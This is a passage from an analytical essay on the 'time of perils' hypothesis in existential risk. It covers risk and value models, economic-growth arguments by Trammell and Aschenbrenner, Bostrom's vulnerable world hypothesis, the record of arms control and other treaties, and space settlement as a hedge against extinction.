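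As Rethink Priorities points out, a hypothesis that allows any number of filters is more plausible than one that allows exactly one. It is also less useful until someone specifies the number. A second century of 20 percent risk removes only a fifth of the value beyond it, and ten such centuries remove about nine tenths. Long calm periods don't give astronomical value if the danger keeps returning. If one century in every ten were dangerous forever, the future would be worth only 40*v*, even with no risk in the other nine, and cutting this century's risk by a tenth would be worth 1*v*.

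The report combines four paths of risk with five paths of value. For an action that cuts risk by one ten-thousandth of its level for 50 years, the results include these, in years of present human existence:

| Path of risk | Constant value | Linear growth | Cubic growth | Logistic growth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constant | 0.0047 | 0.027 | 3.4 | 1,800 |
| One perilous period | 0.088 | 9.1 | 546,000 | 86,200 |
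| Two perilous periods | 0.073 | 7.4 | 441,000 | 69,900 |
| Exponential decay | 0.0050 | 0.031 | 5.6 | 2,030 |

With constant value, replacing constant risk with a single perilous period multiplies the value of the action by only about 19. The figures fit a perilous period of about a century followed by a yearly risk of about 0.01 percent, as in the worked example. That yearly risk is about 1 percent per century, the highest post-peril risk in Thorstad's table. A lower post-peril risk would give much larger values.

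The assumption about how value changes over time matters far more than the number of perilous periods. With one perilous period, cubic growth makes the action about 6 million times as valuable as constant value does, while adding a second perilous period lowers the action's value by about 18 percent. (The report's prose gives 11 million and 25 percent, which don't match its table.) Under constant risk, logistic growth makes the action more valuable than cubic growth does, because the growth comes early enough for people to enjoy it before they die out. With one perilous period the order reverses, since humanity is likely to last long enough for cubic growth to overtake logistic growth, which levels off.

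The time of perils also changes how long an action needs to last. With constant value, extending the effect from 50 to 500 years makes it about six times as valuable under constant risk but little more than twice as valuable with one perilous period, because little risk remains to be reduced after the danger passes. An effect lasting 2,000 years is worth more with two perilous periods than with one (0.38 years against 0.31) because it is still working when the second begins. Believing in a single perilous period therefore weakens the case for building institutions that last for millennia, while believing in several strengthens it.

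In the report's last path, risk declines smoothly towards a floor. The risk in year *t* is *r*₀e^(−*λt*) + *r*∞, where *r*₀ is the initial size of the temporary risk, *λ* is the rate at which it fades, and *r*∞ is the floor. The value of the future stays finite in these calculations only because the floor is above zero. When value is constant, the table shows almost the same results for this path as for constant risk. The decline is evidently too slow to help much while humanity is still likely to be alive.

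The value of reducing risk this century depends heavily on how fast the risk declines afterwards. Suppose the hazard rate starts at 0.223 per century and falls towards a floor of 0.1 percent. If the part above the floor halves every century, cutting this century's risk by a tenth is worth about 13*v*, close to the 16*v* it is worth when the perilous period lasts two centuries. If that part halves every ten centuries, the same cut is worth about 1.1*v*, even though the risk eventually falls to the same floor.

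## Whether technology and economic growth eventually lower risk

*High risk, low reward* points out that pessimists who blame technology for today's danger need to explain why more technology should end it. The most detailed answer comes from economics. Progress makes people richer, and richer people may be willing to give up much more consumption to stay safe.

### Speed and time spent in danger

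The effect of faster progress depends on whether the danger is a state risk, which builds up over time, or a transition risk, which comes from making a change. Faster progress reduces exposure to state risks. A stage of technology that carries a hazard of 0.1 percent a year and lasts fifty years adds 0.05 to the cumulative risk, *H*. If progress is twice as fast, the stage lasts twenty-five years and adds only 0.025. Trammell and Aschenbrenner show that this works even when the next stage is more dangerous, because people reach that stage sooner but also get through it sooner. Speeding up raises the chance of long-run survival if *H* is finite, but a temporary burst of progress makes no difference if *H* is infinite, because catastrophe is then certain either way.

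Stopping progress permanently would keep the hazard at its present level, so catastrophe would eventually be certain. Trammell and Aschenbrenner imagine a shock that returns the world to its condition in 1924. The yearly hazard may have been lower then, but humanity would have to live through the nuclear standoffs of the twentieth century again. If it kept repeating that century, it would presumably destroy itself eventually.

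As they acknowledge, none of this gives any reason to think that humanity will become safe. The argument also requires everything that affects risk to speed up together. Suppose instead that safety measures improve at a pace independent of technology, so that the hazard is *A*/(1 + *t*)², where *A* is the level of technology and *t* is time. If technology grows like (1 + *t*)^0.5, *H* approaches 2 and humanity has a 13.5 percent chance of surviving forever. If technology grows like (1 + *t*)^1.5, *H* has no limit and catastrophe is certain, because the faster growth in technology keeps the hazard from falling quickly enough.

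### Aschenbrenner's first model

Aschenbrenner's original paper, drafted in 2019 and released in 2020, gives a reason to expect risk to fall eventually. In its model, the economy produces consumption goods, *C*, and safety goods, *Z*, such as pollution control and laboratory protection. The hazard is a constant times *C*^*ε*/*Z*^*β*, so it rises with consumption and falls with the quantity of safety goods.

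If *β* is larger than *ε*, doubling both consumption and safety goods lowers the hazard, and a society that always spends the same share on safety keeps getting safer. If *ε* is moderately larger, a fixed share is not enough, but people move workers and scientists from consumption to safety as they get richer, so the hazard first rises and then falls. If *ε* is much larger and research brings rapidly diminishing returns, nothing can prevent an eventual catastrophe.

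Aschenbrenner's hump-shaped path is an existential risk Kuznets curve. Economists use the term "Kuznets curve", after Simon Kuznets, for a path that rises and then falls with wealth. The best-known example is pollution, which gets worse as poor countries industrialize and may improve once they can afford to clean up.

Thorstad counts this among the best arguments for the time of perils hypothesis, but has several objections. One is that although consumption causes climate change, pessimists worry more about AI and engineered diseases, where the danger comes from what people know how to do. A commenter on *Existential Risk and Economic Growth* (2019), the forum post in which Aschenbrenner presented his draft, defended the argument on the grounds that ideas are harmless until people act on them. Knowledge of synthetic biology, for example, becomes dangerous when many laboratories use it to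 make exotic organisms. The commenter conceded that this defence works less well for AI, where one system might do as much damage as a hundred.

Thorstad also doubts that a society can always become safer by moving workers and researchers into safety work. Full protection from asteroids would require technology to deflect them, which no amount of labour can replace. Developing that technology may increase the danger, since it could also be used to push an asteroid towards Earth. Finally, Aschenbrenner assumes that society divides its resources in the best way, although every country would prefer to let others pay for preventing extinction.

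### Growing rich enough to be careful

The 2024 version by Trammell and Aschenbrenner answers the first objection by making technology itself the source of danger:

hazard = constant × *A*^*α* × *x*^*β*

Here *A* is the level of technology, which also sets the most that people could consume. They consume a share *x* of that maximum, so consumption is *Ax*, and they give up the rest for safety, for example by paying for pandemic detection or banning a profitable but dangerous process. The exponent *α* measures how fast technology raises the hazard when *x* stays the same, and *β* measures how fast sacrifices lower it.

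Suppose *α* is 1 and *β* is 2. If technology doubles and people consume everything they can, the hazard doubles. If they keep their old standard of living and spend all the new capacity on safety, *x* halves, and the hazard is 2 × (1/2)², or half its old level. People can use new technology to lower the hazard this way whenever *β* is greater than *α*. Otherwise, they can lower it only by becoming poorer, and can avoid catastrophe only if consumption falls to zero.

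Trammell and Aschenbrenner therefore assume that *β* is greater than *α*. They believe that the new model withstands Thorstad's criticism, but they seem to assume much of what Thorstad doubts. Their assumption implies that a society with enough spare capacity can always add more safety than its new technology removes. That is plausible for pandemics, where richer countries can afford better ventilation, surveillance and vaccines. It is much less obvious for a technology that nobody knows how to make safe.

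An imaginary planner chooses *x* at every moment, weighing consumption against the chance of losing the whole future, and may care little about distant generations. The planner becomes more careful mainly because extra consumption matters less to people who already have a lot. The curvature of utility, *γ*, measures how quickly the value of extra consumption declines. In the simulation *γ* is 1.5, and the utility of consuming *C* is 2(1 − 1/√*C*), measured so that a life at *C* = 1 is no better than death. When consumption quadruples from 4 to 16, utility rises from 1 to 1.5. Quadrupling it again, to 64, adds only 0.25. Over the same range, the value of a year of life rises from 2 to 6 and then to 14 times a year's consumption.

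When people are poor, they gain a lot from consumption and have less to lose, so the planner sets *x* to 1 and the hazard rises with technology. Above a certain level of wealth, the planner starts to sacrifice consumption for safety, and these sacrifices grow quickly enough to lower the hazard. In this simple version, society does nothing for safety until the hazard peaks. Trammell and Aschenbrenner note that a small change to the formula would let precautions begin earlier without affecting the long run.

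Whether humanity can survive in the long run depends on *γ*. The planner gives up consumption until the cost of losing another 1 percent of it equals the benefit, which is proportional to the hazard times the value of civilization's future. If *γ* is greater than 1, utility has a ceiling, so the value of the future levels off while the cost of a 1 percent sacrifice keeps shrinking. The cost and benefit stay equal only if the hazard shrinks too. It falls exponentially, so the cumulative risk is finite and humanity has a chance of surviving indefinitely. If *γ* is exactly 1, the hazard falls like 1/*t*, too slowly for the cumulative risk to be finite. If *γ* is less than 1, the hazard settles at a positive level.

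Macroeconomic studies often put *γ* between 1 and 2, which favours survival. But these estimates come from the choices of people at familiar levels of wealth, and the model predicts survival only if *γ* stays above 1 for people hundreds or thousands of times richer.

### How quickly the simulated risk falls

The simulation begins in 1949, when a nuclear war between superpowers first became possible, and technology grows by 2 percent a year. Trammell and Aschenbrenner chose the other numbers so that the hazard is about 0.1 percent a year today and peaks about 25 years from now. The 0.1 percent figure comes from the economist Nicholas Stern's 2007 work on climate change. In the simulation, humanity's chance of long-run survival from today onwards is about 65 percent, and a sudden ten-year leap in technology would raise it by about 0.7 percentage points.

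These results illustrate the mechanism and are not a forecast. The present hazard and the date of the peak are inputs, so the simulation provides no evidence about either.

The fall in risk is also slower than most believers in a time of perils expect. After the peak, the hazard declines by only about 0.4 percent a year in the long run. A rough calculation from the simulation's parameters gives a risk of about 14 percent over the next hundred years, 10 percent over the following hundred, and 1 percent per century only after about seven centuries. By then technology would allow nearly a million times today's consumption, but people would give up more than 99.9 percent of it for safety, leaving them about 300 times what they consume today. If growth slowed long before that, the risk would stay high for longer or never become low.

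Even this slow decline can make reducing risk very valuable. If risk eventually falls to a natural level of 0.01 percent per century, cutting this century's risk by a tenth is worth about 100*v*, compared with 0.1*v* under constant risk. The same cut raises the chance of long-run survival by about one percentage point. A cut of about 7 percent would raise it as much as the ten-year leap, even though moving all technology forward by a decade would be an enormous achievement.

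### When progress itself is the danger

If risk comes from introducing new technologies, introducing them faster may not reduce it. The economist Charles Jones's "Russian roulette" model of 2016 treats each advance as another pull of the trigger. Bostrom similarly describes humanity drawing inventions from an urn that may contain a fatal one. Doubling the pace of advances doubles the yearly hazard but halves the number of years needed to reach a given level of technology, so the total risk of getting there stays the same. In Jones's model, only stopping lowers the risk, and people should eventually stop if *γ* is greater than 1.

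*The A.I. Dilemma* (Jones 2023, published as an article in 2024) applies similar reasoning to AI, which might bring both rapid growth and extinction. According to *AI acceleration*, an article in the newsletter Faster, please!, Jones finds that even infinite wealth might not justify the risk unless AI also helps people live longer. Suppose, for example, that a year of life is now worth four times a year's consumption, as in Trammell and Aschenbrenner's simulation, and people can either stay as they are or gamble once for unlimited wealth. If *γ* is 2, unlimited wealth would raise their utility by only a quarter, so they should refuse a risk of extinction above 20 percent. If *γ* is 3, the limit is 11 percent. Longer lives are worth more than this kind of wealth because an extra year of good life doesn't lose its value as people get richer.

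Trammell and Aschenbrenner extend their model by multiplying the hazard by the speed of progress raised to a power, *ζ*. With no change in policy, doubling the speed multiplies the total risk over a given stretch of technology by 2^(*ζ* − 1). If *ζ* is 1, speed makes no difference to the total risk, as in Jones's models. If *ζ* is 2, doubling the speed doubles the total risk, perhaps because regulators can't keep up with many experiments at once.

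A planner who responds to the danger can change this result. Faster progress raises the yearly hazard, which is a reason to sacrifice more consumption for safety while it lasts. Once society has begun making such sacrifices, a brief acceleration lowers the total risk as long as *ζ* is below 1 + *β*/(*γ* − 1), which is 5 with the simulation's values of *β* and *γ*. Before that point, which the simulation puts about 25 years from now, the limit is 1. The higher limit also depends on precautions that can cover many experiments without being repeated for each one. Testing wastewater for new diseases is one example, but safety equipment doesn't qualify because every laboratory needs its own.

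In the December 2025 version of the paper, Trammell and Aschenbrenner examine which rate of growth gives the lowest cumulative risk. They now conclude that this rate is typically positive and "may easily be high". They add, in a passage quoted in the business newsletter article *Strategy* (2PM, 2026), that transition risk can make the safest rate finite, but any state risk keeps it above zero.

Whether the world should speed up or slow down then depends on how much of the present risk is state risk and how much is transition risk. In the discussion under Aschenbrenner's post, Trammell guessed that most of it comes from things that already exist, such as nuclear stockpiles. For illustration, he supposed that halting growth would lower the current risk from 1 to 0.8 percent per century. If the transition hazard grows with the square of speed, the safest speed on these numbers is twice the present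 one. Over the same amount of technological progress, doubling the speed halves the state risk from 0.8 to 0.4 percent and doubles the transition risk from 0.2 to 0.4 percent, so the total falls from 1 to 0.8 percent. If the shares are reversed, the safest speed is half the present one.

If most of this century's risk comes from the arrival of advanced AI, we are closer to the second case, at least as that arrival approaches. 2PM therefore goes too far in concluding that when danger exists, "speed is the only instrument that compresses exposure". If the safest rate is positive, permanent stagnation is not the safest option, but the present rate could still be too high.

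### Rivals instead of a planner

The researcher Carl Shulman objects that treating safety as one planner's choice means "assuming away approximately all of the problem". A planner for the whole world would spend nothing on nuclear arsenals because it would have no rivals. After the SARS outbreak, it would have built up enough protective equipment and disease surveillance to stop COVID-19. Governments did neither, which Shulman blames on rivalry and on each country bearing only a small part of the global loss. A country that fears conquest may keep building dangerous weapons however rich it becomes.

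Rich societies seem to buy more safety. Clancy lists signs of this, including the growing shares of research and total spending that go to health, the rising cost of complying with American health, safety and environmental rules since 1970, and more research on alternative energy. But most of this spending protects the people who pay for it. A hospital mainly benefits its own patients, whereas a country that gives up a dangerous weapon also protects its rivals and may leave itself weaker. The trend supports the part of the model about wealth but does not answer Shulman.

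There is also evidence that governments spend far too little on extinction risks. In *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?*, Shulman and Thornley argue that ordinary cost-benefit analysis supports preventing catastrophes even without concern for the distant future. In his lecture *The economics of human extinction* (Australian Treasury, 2026), the economist and politician Andrew Leigh reports that in some versions of Jones's model, spending 1 percent of GDP a year on reducing AI risk is worthwhile even if future generations count for nothing. Worldwide, that would be about $1 trillion a year. Ord estimated that in 2020 the world spent about $100 million specifically on reducing existential risk. Trammell and Aschenbrenner think this figure leaves out a great deal, such as the cost of regulation, but even a hundred times as much would be only a hundredth of $1 trillion.

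Changing the simulation gives a rough idea of how much poor coordination could raise the risk. Suppose governments act as if a catastrophe would destroy only a tenth of what it really would, because each counts only its own citizens. They then start making sacrifices about 80 years later, the hazard peaks at nearly 1 percent a year instead of 0.18 percent, and the chance of long-run survival falls from 65 to about 10 percent. Growth would still bring safety eventually, but a catastrophe would probably happen first. An arms race could be worse, because richer rivals can also afford more weapons.

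A defender of the model could reply that impatience is the larger problem. The United States might pay about ten times as much to prevent a catastrophe if it valued foreigners as highly as Americans, but many thousands of times as much if it valued Americans in the distant future as highly as those alive now. However, more concern for the future could also make rivalry fiercer, since each side would have more reason to fight over whose values last.

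Trammell and Aschenbrenner accept that bad policy could reduce or reverse the benefit of faster growth. They add that slowing down would be safer only if the policy failure were severe and long-lasting enough to outweigh the safety that wealth brings. Shulman's examples suggest that such failures are common. The best support for the model's optimistic conclusion would be evidence that countries cooperate more on shared dangers as they grow richer. General spending on health and safety doesn't show this.

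Their results are also compatible with slowing particular dangerous technologies. The paper compares faster and slower progress across all technologies at once, and they say that speeding up vaccines while discouraging tools for engineering pathogens may well reduce pandemic risk more than changing the overall pace. In the model, growth makes people safer largely by making them willing to accept strict limits on dangerous technology, so the model does not support growth without regulation.

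### Faster science and engineered pandemics

Clancy applies the question to whether a donor should pay to make science more productive. In the main model, the average dollar spent on science does about 70 times as much good as a dollar given to someone who earns $50,000 a year, because it makes later generations richer and healthier. But science may also soon let small groups design deadly viruses. Clancy calls the period that follows a time of perils, and faster science would make it begin sooner.

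If these viruses could never end civilization, the benefits of science would outweigh the harm as long as the new dangers killed less than about 0.15 percent of people a year, or roughly 12 million at today's population. Even the more worried experts in the 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament forecast death rates well below that.

The answer changes when extinction is included. If the experts' forecasts are right, then in one version of the model, speeding up science does more harm than good when the future is worth more than 100 years of present welfare. That threshold is only 1*v*, and a future with a constant 20 percent risk in every century is worth 4*v*. A pessimist who trusts the experts would therefore oppose faster science even without believing that risk will ever fall. With the superforecasters' much lower forecasts, the future would have to be worth vastly more before the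 risk outweighed the benefits.

Faster science looks better if it also ends the dangerous period sooner. The tournament offers some evidence on this, since it asked when a pandemic would kill more than 1 percent of humanity within five years. Comparing the median forecasts for successive dates gives these yearly risks:

| Origin of the pandemic | Forecasters | 2022–2030 | 2030–2050 | 2050–2100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
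| Engineered pathogen | Experts | 0.15% | 0.34% | 0.05% |
| Engineered pathogen | Superforecasters | 0.03% | 0.06% | 0.05% |
| Other pathogen | Experts | 0.13% | 0.20% | 0.07% |
| Other pathogen | Superforecasters | 0.06% | 0.06% | 0.04% |

The experts' forecasts for engineered pathogens look like a Kuznets curve, with the yearly risk doubling and then falling to a seventh of its peak. The superforecasters expect a rise but hardly any decline. Both groups expect less danger from other pathogens after 2050, so part of the decline the experts forecast may reflect general progress in medicine. These pandemics would fall far short of causing extinction, and defences that stop most outbreaks might still fail against a virus designed to defeat them.

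Even if the risk does fall, faster science brings safety sooner only if the defences come from the same research as the weapons. Clancy describes a case where advances in AI, which depend little on academic science, might eventually eliminate the threat from engineered viruses. Faster biology would then bring the weapons sooner but not the defences, so people would spend more years in danger.

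## Whether wisdom and institutions can keep risk low

Wealth makes people safer only if they spend it on safety, and governments that distrust each other or plan only as far as the next election may not do so. Sagan blamed the danger on failings of this kind, writing that people had become powerful "without becoming commensurately wise". If people became wise enough to handle that power, the dangerous period could end.

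Bostrom suggested in 2014 that an optimist could expect humanity's "sanity level" to rise this century as prejudices recede and people get used to thinking about global risks. In *We Have the Power to Destroy Ourselves Without the Wisdom*, Ord (2020) compares humanity to an adolescent, since our species is about 200,000 years old and species typically last about a million years. On that scale, a four-year election cycle corresponds to a few hours of a human life, and planning three elections ahead corresponds to planning half a day ahead.

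Ord hopes that humanity will acquire what he calls civilizational virtues, such as prudence, patience, self-discipline and unity. These are traits of humanity as a whole, and a group can have traits that its members lack. For instance, a parliament with two chambers may act more cautiously than most of its members would alone. Humanity could therefore become more patient even if the average person didn't. Wales already has a commissioner who questions the government on behalf of future generations. Ord also suggests a political chamber to review laws for the sake of future generations, and a "constitution for humanity" that would keep risk low while leaving other choices open.

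### What ordinary improvement would achieve

In *High risk, low reward*, Thorstad objects that neither Sagan nor Ord explains what wisdom consists of, why it should grow quickly or how it would reduce risk so much. Familiar trends toward less prejudice and more concern for the future might lead people to take existential risk more seriously, but Thorstad doubts that they could reduce the risk many times over.

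Political unity would strengthen the incentive to prevent a global catastrophe. If a country has 5 percent of the world's population and its government cares only about its own citizens, that government counts a twentieth of the loss. A world government would count all of it, so its incentive would be twenty times as strong. Thorstad treats twenty as the upper limit because many countries have at least 5 percent of the world's people.

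In fact only India and China do. The United States has about 4 percent of the world's population, which gives a factor of about 24. The factor is nearly 60 for Russia, which has less than 2 percent, and about 120 for Britain. The correction matters because the United States and Russia own most of the world's nuclear weapons, but it doesn't overturn the argument. Even if 20 times the incentive cut risk by a factor of 20, a risk of 20 percent per century would fall only to 1 percent. Reaching 0.1 percent would require cutting it by a factor of 200.

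Patience could reduce risk further, since most of the people an existential catastrophe would affect haven't been born. If unity made risk twenty times lower and patience made it another ten times lower, together they would provide the 200-fold reduction needed. Thorstad accepts that several virtues together might be enough, but sees no way for impatient voters to create a government willing to make great sacrifices for the distant future. They would probably vote such a government out. This is a strong objection to relying on elected governments, though voters sometimes accept courts and constitutions that restrain them.

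### Concern and coordination

Shulman's point about nuclear arsenals implies that a world authority without rivals could end an arms race altogether, instead of reducing the danger by a factor of twenty. Considering only how much governments care about a catastrophe leaves out this additional benefit of unity.

Suppose rivalry accounts for 15 percentage points of a 20 percent risk per century. If unity eliminates that part and divides the rest by twenty, the remaining risk is 0.25 percent per century, a quarter of the 1 percent that Thorstad's factor alone would give. For the risk to fall to 0.1 percent this way, rivalry would have to account for 18 of the 20 points.

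The Cold War suggests that coordination can matter more than concern about the danger. Bostrom estimates in *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* that getting rid of all or most nuclear weapons could have saved more than ten trillion dollars and reduced the danger. Both superpowers had good selfish reasons to disarm, but neither could make sure the other would do the same.

### Black balls in the urn

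Bostrom (2019) describes a more specific way for risk to fall. He compares inventing technologies to drawing balls from an urn and never being able to put them back. Most balls drawn so far have been white (beneficial) or grey (mixed), but a black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilization that invents it.

Nuclear weapons are grey partly because they require several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are hard to make. Bostrom imagines a world in which a sheet of glass, a piece of metal and a battery were enough to build one. Physics students everywhere could have worked out the method, and a few people would have used it.

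The vulnerable world hypothesis holds that, if technology keeps advancing, some set of capabilities will eventually make the devastation of civilization extremely likely unless the world leaves its "semi-anarchic default condition". In that condition, states can't reliably stop individuals from committing serious crimes, no world body can reliably make states cooperate, and people have widely varying motives. Bostrom describes four ways in which such a world could be vulnerable:

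- **Easy nukes:** individuals or small groups can cause mass destruction, and some of them want to.
- **Safe first strike:** powerful states gain by using a devastating weapon, for example because whoever attacks first survives.
- **Worse global warming:** huge numbers of people each gain from an action that does a little harm, and the harm adds up to a disaster.
- **Surprising strangelets:** a technology has a hidden danger that even careful, cooperative people would miss. In 1954 an American hydrogen bomb exploded with a force of 15 megatons instead of the expected 6, because scientists had overlooked a nuclear reaction.

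Greater wisdom would do little about the first of these. Bostrom estimates that halving the number of people willing to destroy civilization would cut this risk by only 5 or 10 percent. If the number of attackers needed for a disaster is equally likely to fall in any tenfold range between one and a million, halving the supply of attackers lowers the chance that there are enough of them by about five percentage points. Better attitudes could help much more with a first strike, where a few governments make the decision. Bostrom points out that the scenario would be far less alarming if the rivals felt about each other as Finland and Sweden do.

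Bostrom argues that protecting the world against most black balls would require both extremely effective policing and a global authority able to settle the most dangerous disputes. In one illustration, everybody wears a tag with cameras and microphones, software analyzes the recordings, and officers intervene when something looks suspicious. This would cost $140 per person a year, less than 1 percent of world output. Waiting until a black ball appears may not work, because such a system would take years to build and there could be only days of warning.

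This gives the time of perils hypothesis the mechanism that Thorstad finds missing, but if the urn contains a black ball, surviving a few more centuries doesn't bring safety unless people build these powers or find a cheap defence. Bostrom leaves open whether the vulnerable world hypothesis is true. It also concerns smaller disasters than the models do, since the death of 15 percent of humanity would count as devastation, and civilization could recover from that.

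### The danger of too much control

A government strong enough to stop every attack could also stop every rebellion, so if it became a tyranny it could be permanent, which would itself be an existential catastrophe. Bostrom accepts that a world government might fall into the hands of a group that never allowed an alternative, and that a surveillance system built with good intentions could give a later tyrant "turnkey totalitarianism".

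Rival states offer some protection, the economist Bryan Caplan argues in a chapter quoted on Econlib (2005), because totalitarian regimes are most vulnerable when power passes to new leaders. To keep up with freer rivals, a regime has to let its future leaders see the outside world, and what they see may destroy their faith in the system. A world government would have no rivals to keep up with. The Cato Institute's *Cosmopolitan Case against World Government* adds that people harmed by its policies would have nowhere else to go.

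In a later Econlib post (2008), Caplan guesses that there is a 5 percent chance that a totalitarian world government will emerge in the next thousand years and last at least another thousand. Spread evenly, that is about 0.5 percent per century. Such a government might not be permanent, but if it were, this danger alone would be five times the 0.1 percent target. If two centuries of peril at 20 percent per century are followed by a risk of 0.5 percent per century, cutting this century's risk by a tenth is worth 3.2*v* instead of 16*v*.

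Bostrom replies that some risk of tyranny might be worth accepting for protection from black balls, and that a careful project begun in calm times might be safer than one begun in a panic. He also suggests requiring several independent bodies to approve any use of the surveillance system. For someone who thinks there is a 20 percent chance of existential catastrophe this century, an extra half a percent of risk could be worth accepting, but much less so if that extra risk continues in every later century.

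### The record of treaties and institutions

The world's nuclear arsenals peaked at about 70,000 warheads in 1986 and have since shrunk to roughly 12,000. Only nine states have nuclear weapons, and nobody has used one in war since 1945. Bostrom gives treaties and nonproliferation efforts part of the credit, but luck and fear of retaliation probably helped too.

The limits have been less durable. New START, which allowed the United States and Russia 1,550 deployed strategic warheads each, expired in February 2026 after fifteen years. This left the two countries without a bilateral limit on such weapons for the first time in decades (Lewis and Stein, 2026, *(Just Like) New START is Over*). Russia had offered to keep the main limits for a while. According to *Как американское «лучшее» стало врагом хорошего* (2026), an article in the Russian newspaper Kommersant, Washington wanted a better agreement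 that would include China. In late September, *Kremlin Says US-Russia Arms Control Talks Should Have Started ‘Yesterday’* (DeCamp, 2026) reported that negotiations had still not begun.

In November the leaders of the United States, China and Russia met in Shenzhen and declared that nuclear war must never be fought. Renshaw and Hunnicutt (2026), in *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit*, report that the leaders promised talks on nuclear risks but set no timetable and did not commit to reducing their arsenals. China has long resisted formal talks because its arsenal is much smaller than the other two. Croucher (2026), in *Trump, Xi, and Putin's warless peace declaration*, notes that Reagan and Gorbachev made the same declaration about nuclear war in 1985.

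The Biological Weapons Convention has been in force since 1975 and binds 189 countries. But it has no independent body to inspect them, a weakness Prior (2026) emphasizes in *With 189 Nations Bound By A Bio-Weapons Ban*. The Soviet Union joined the convention and then secretly ran the largest biological weapons programme in history. Khotcholava (2026) argues in *Strengthening the Biological Weapons Convention to address the biothreat spectrum* that members now need measures against a wider range of threats, including ones that AI makes possible.

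The eradication of smallpox is the best example of lasting success. The World Health Organization stepped up its campaign in 1967, with support from both superpowers, and the last natural case occurred in Somalia ten years later. The result has survived half a century of political change because it doesn't depend on continued agreement. The virus infects only humans, so once the chain of infection ended, it could return only if people released or recreated it. Laboratories in the United States and Russia still keep samples, and scientists have built a related virus, horsepox, using DNA fragments bought from a company.

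Few other dangers can end in this way. People still know how to make a weapon after the last one is gone, and new diseases keep appearing. Governments have been slow to agree on how to deal with new diseases. WHO's *Member States advance negotiations on pathogen access and benefit-sharing* (2026) reports that they were still negotiating a central part of their pandemic agreement in September 2026, more than six years after COVID-19 began to spread.

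AI has even weaker international rules. No global treaty limits how powerful or dangerous a country's AI systems may be. The Council of Europe opened a binding convention on AI for signature in 2024, but it mainly protects human rights and democracy, and countries that join don't have to apply it to national security. Competition makes stricter limits harder to agree on. Bostrom describes a leading developer who must either launch an AI before it is safe or give up the lead to somebody more reckless.

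### What a risk of 0.1 percent would take

To keep risk below 0.1 percent per century, institutions would have to hold it to about 1 in 100,000 a year. If ten potentially fatal crises or inventions arose each century, institutions would have to contain each one with a probability of at least 99.99 percent. Neither the record of arms control nor a few decades without a catastrophe is close to enough evidence of such reliability.

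They would also have to work almost without interruption. If risk returned to 20 percent per century whenever they failed, their failures could total no more than about five months per century, even if there were no risk the rest of the time. When the three leaders met in Shenzhen, New START had been gone for more than nine months. The treaty covered only part of one danger, so its end didn't raise total risk nearly as much as this example assumes, but institutions that need regular renewal are likely to have gaps.

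How long they must last depends on what follows. Suppose again that the perilous period lasts two centuries at 20 percent, that institutions then hold risk at 0.1 percent, and that risk returns to 20 percent when they collapse:

| How long risk stays at 0.1% | Value of the future once the safe period begins | Value of cutting this century's risk by a tenth |
|---|---|---|
| 10 centuries | 14*v* | 0.26*v* |
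| 100 centuries | 99*v* | 1.6*v* |
| 1,000 centuries | 633*v* | 10*v* |
| Forever | 999*v* | 16*v* |

A thousand years of excellent government thus adds little to the case for reducing risk now. The safe period would have to last almost 700 centuries to yield half of the 16*v*. The US Constitution, the oldest written national constitution still in force, is less than two and a half centuries old.

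No single organization would have to survive that long, since each could pass its work to a successor. Institutions could also hold risk down for a few centuries until something more durable replaced them, such as cheap defences against engineered diseases or enforcement by AI. The cut would then be worth the full 16*v*, provided the replacement kept risk equally low and never failed.

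## Whether settling other worlds would protect civilization

Settlements on other worlds might protect humanity even if governments, treaties and safety agencies fail, because a disaster that destroys one world could leave the rest untouched. Sagan thought every civilization must become spacefaring for this reason. In *Space colonization remains the only long-term option for humanity* (2019), the astronomer Milan Ćirković argues that a single biosphere is always more fragile than several. Elon Musk, the founder of the rocket company SpaceX, has given survival as one of his main reasons for settling Mars.

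### Independent losses

Suppose every settlement faces an independent 20 percent risk of destruction per century. The chance of losing five settlements in the same century is 0.2^5, or 1 in 3,125. But they could still disappear one at a time. If lost settlements are never replaced, the last of ten would survive for about 13 centuries on average, compared with 4.5 for a single settlement.

Long-run survival requires settlements to found new ones faster than disasters destroy them. Let *d* be the rate at which each settlement is lost and *b* the rate at which each founds another. A line consists of one settlement and all its descendants, and *q* is the chance that the line eventually dies out. The first event in its history is a loss with probability *d*/(*b* + *d*), which ends the line, or a founding with probability *b*/(*b* + *d*), after which there are two lines that must both die out.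 So

*q* = *d*/(*b* + *d*) + *q*² × *b*/(*b* + *d*).

When *b* is larger than *d*, the chance that a single line eventually dies out is *q* = *d*/*b*, so the chance that *n* independent lines all die out is (*d*/*b*)^*n*. When *b* is equal to or smaller than *d*, every line eventually dies out, however many there are at the start.

A 20 percent risk per century corresponds to a loss rate of 0.223 per century. If each settlement founds another at twice that rate, or about once every 2.2 centuries, a civilization that starts with one settlement has a 50 percent chance of eventually dying out. The chance falls to 3 percent with five starting settlements and about 0.1 percent with ten. If the founding rate is only a tenth higher than the loss rate, a civilization that starts with ten settlements still has a 39 percent chance of dying out.

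The formula assumes unlimited room, which the solar system doesn't have. If there are only ten suitable sites, all of them will eventually be empty at the same time, but that can take a very long time. If all ten start out occupied and survivors refill empty ones at the same doubled rate, humanity would last about 1,050 centuries on average. That implies an extinction risk close to the 0.1 percent per century that the time of perils hypothesis requires, even though each settlement is as dangerous as the pessimist thinks Earth is.

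### Common causes

If the model also includes a danger that destroys every settlement at once, at a rate of *c* per century, the chance of surviving *t* centuries is e^(−*ct*) times the chance of surviving the independent losses. The chance of surviving the independent losses can't exceed one, however many settlements there are, so the long-run hazard can't fall below *c*.

Suppose nine-tenths of the pessimist's hazard strikes settlements separately and one-tenth strikes them all. Then *c* is about 0.022, and humanity can expect to survive for at most 45 centuries. Even if enough settlements existed after only two perilous centuries, cutting this century's risk by a tenth would be worth about 0.7*v*, whereas it would be worth 16*v* if the post-peril risk were 0.1 percent. This leaves out any growth in value that settlement brings. For the risk to fall to 0.1 percent, more than 99.5 percent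 of the present hazard would have to strike settlements separately.

The philosopher Joseph Gottlieb (2023) makes the same point without algebra in *Should we colonize (interstellar) space?*, arguing that settlement removes only the uncorrelated part of the risk. How much it helps therefore depends on which dangers can cross space.

### Which dangers distance stops

| Danger | Ord's estimate for this century | Protection from a self-sufficient settlement on Mars |
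|---|---|---|
| Asteroids, supervolcanoes and other natural causes | 1 in 10,000 | Almost complete |
| Climate change | 1 in 1,000 | Almost complete |
| Nuclear war | 1 in 1,000 | Good, unless the war spreads |
| Engineered pandemics | 1 in 30 | Partial |
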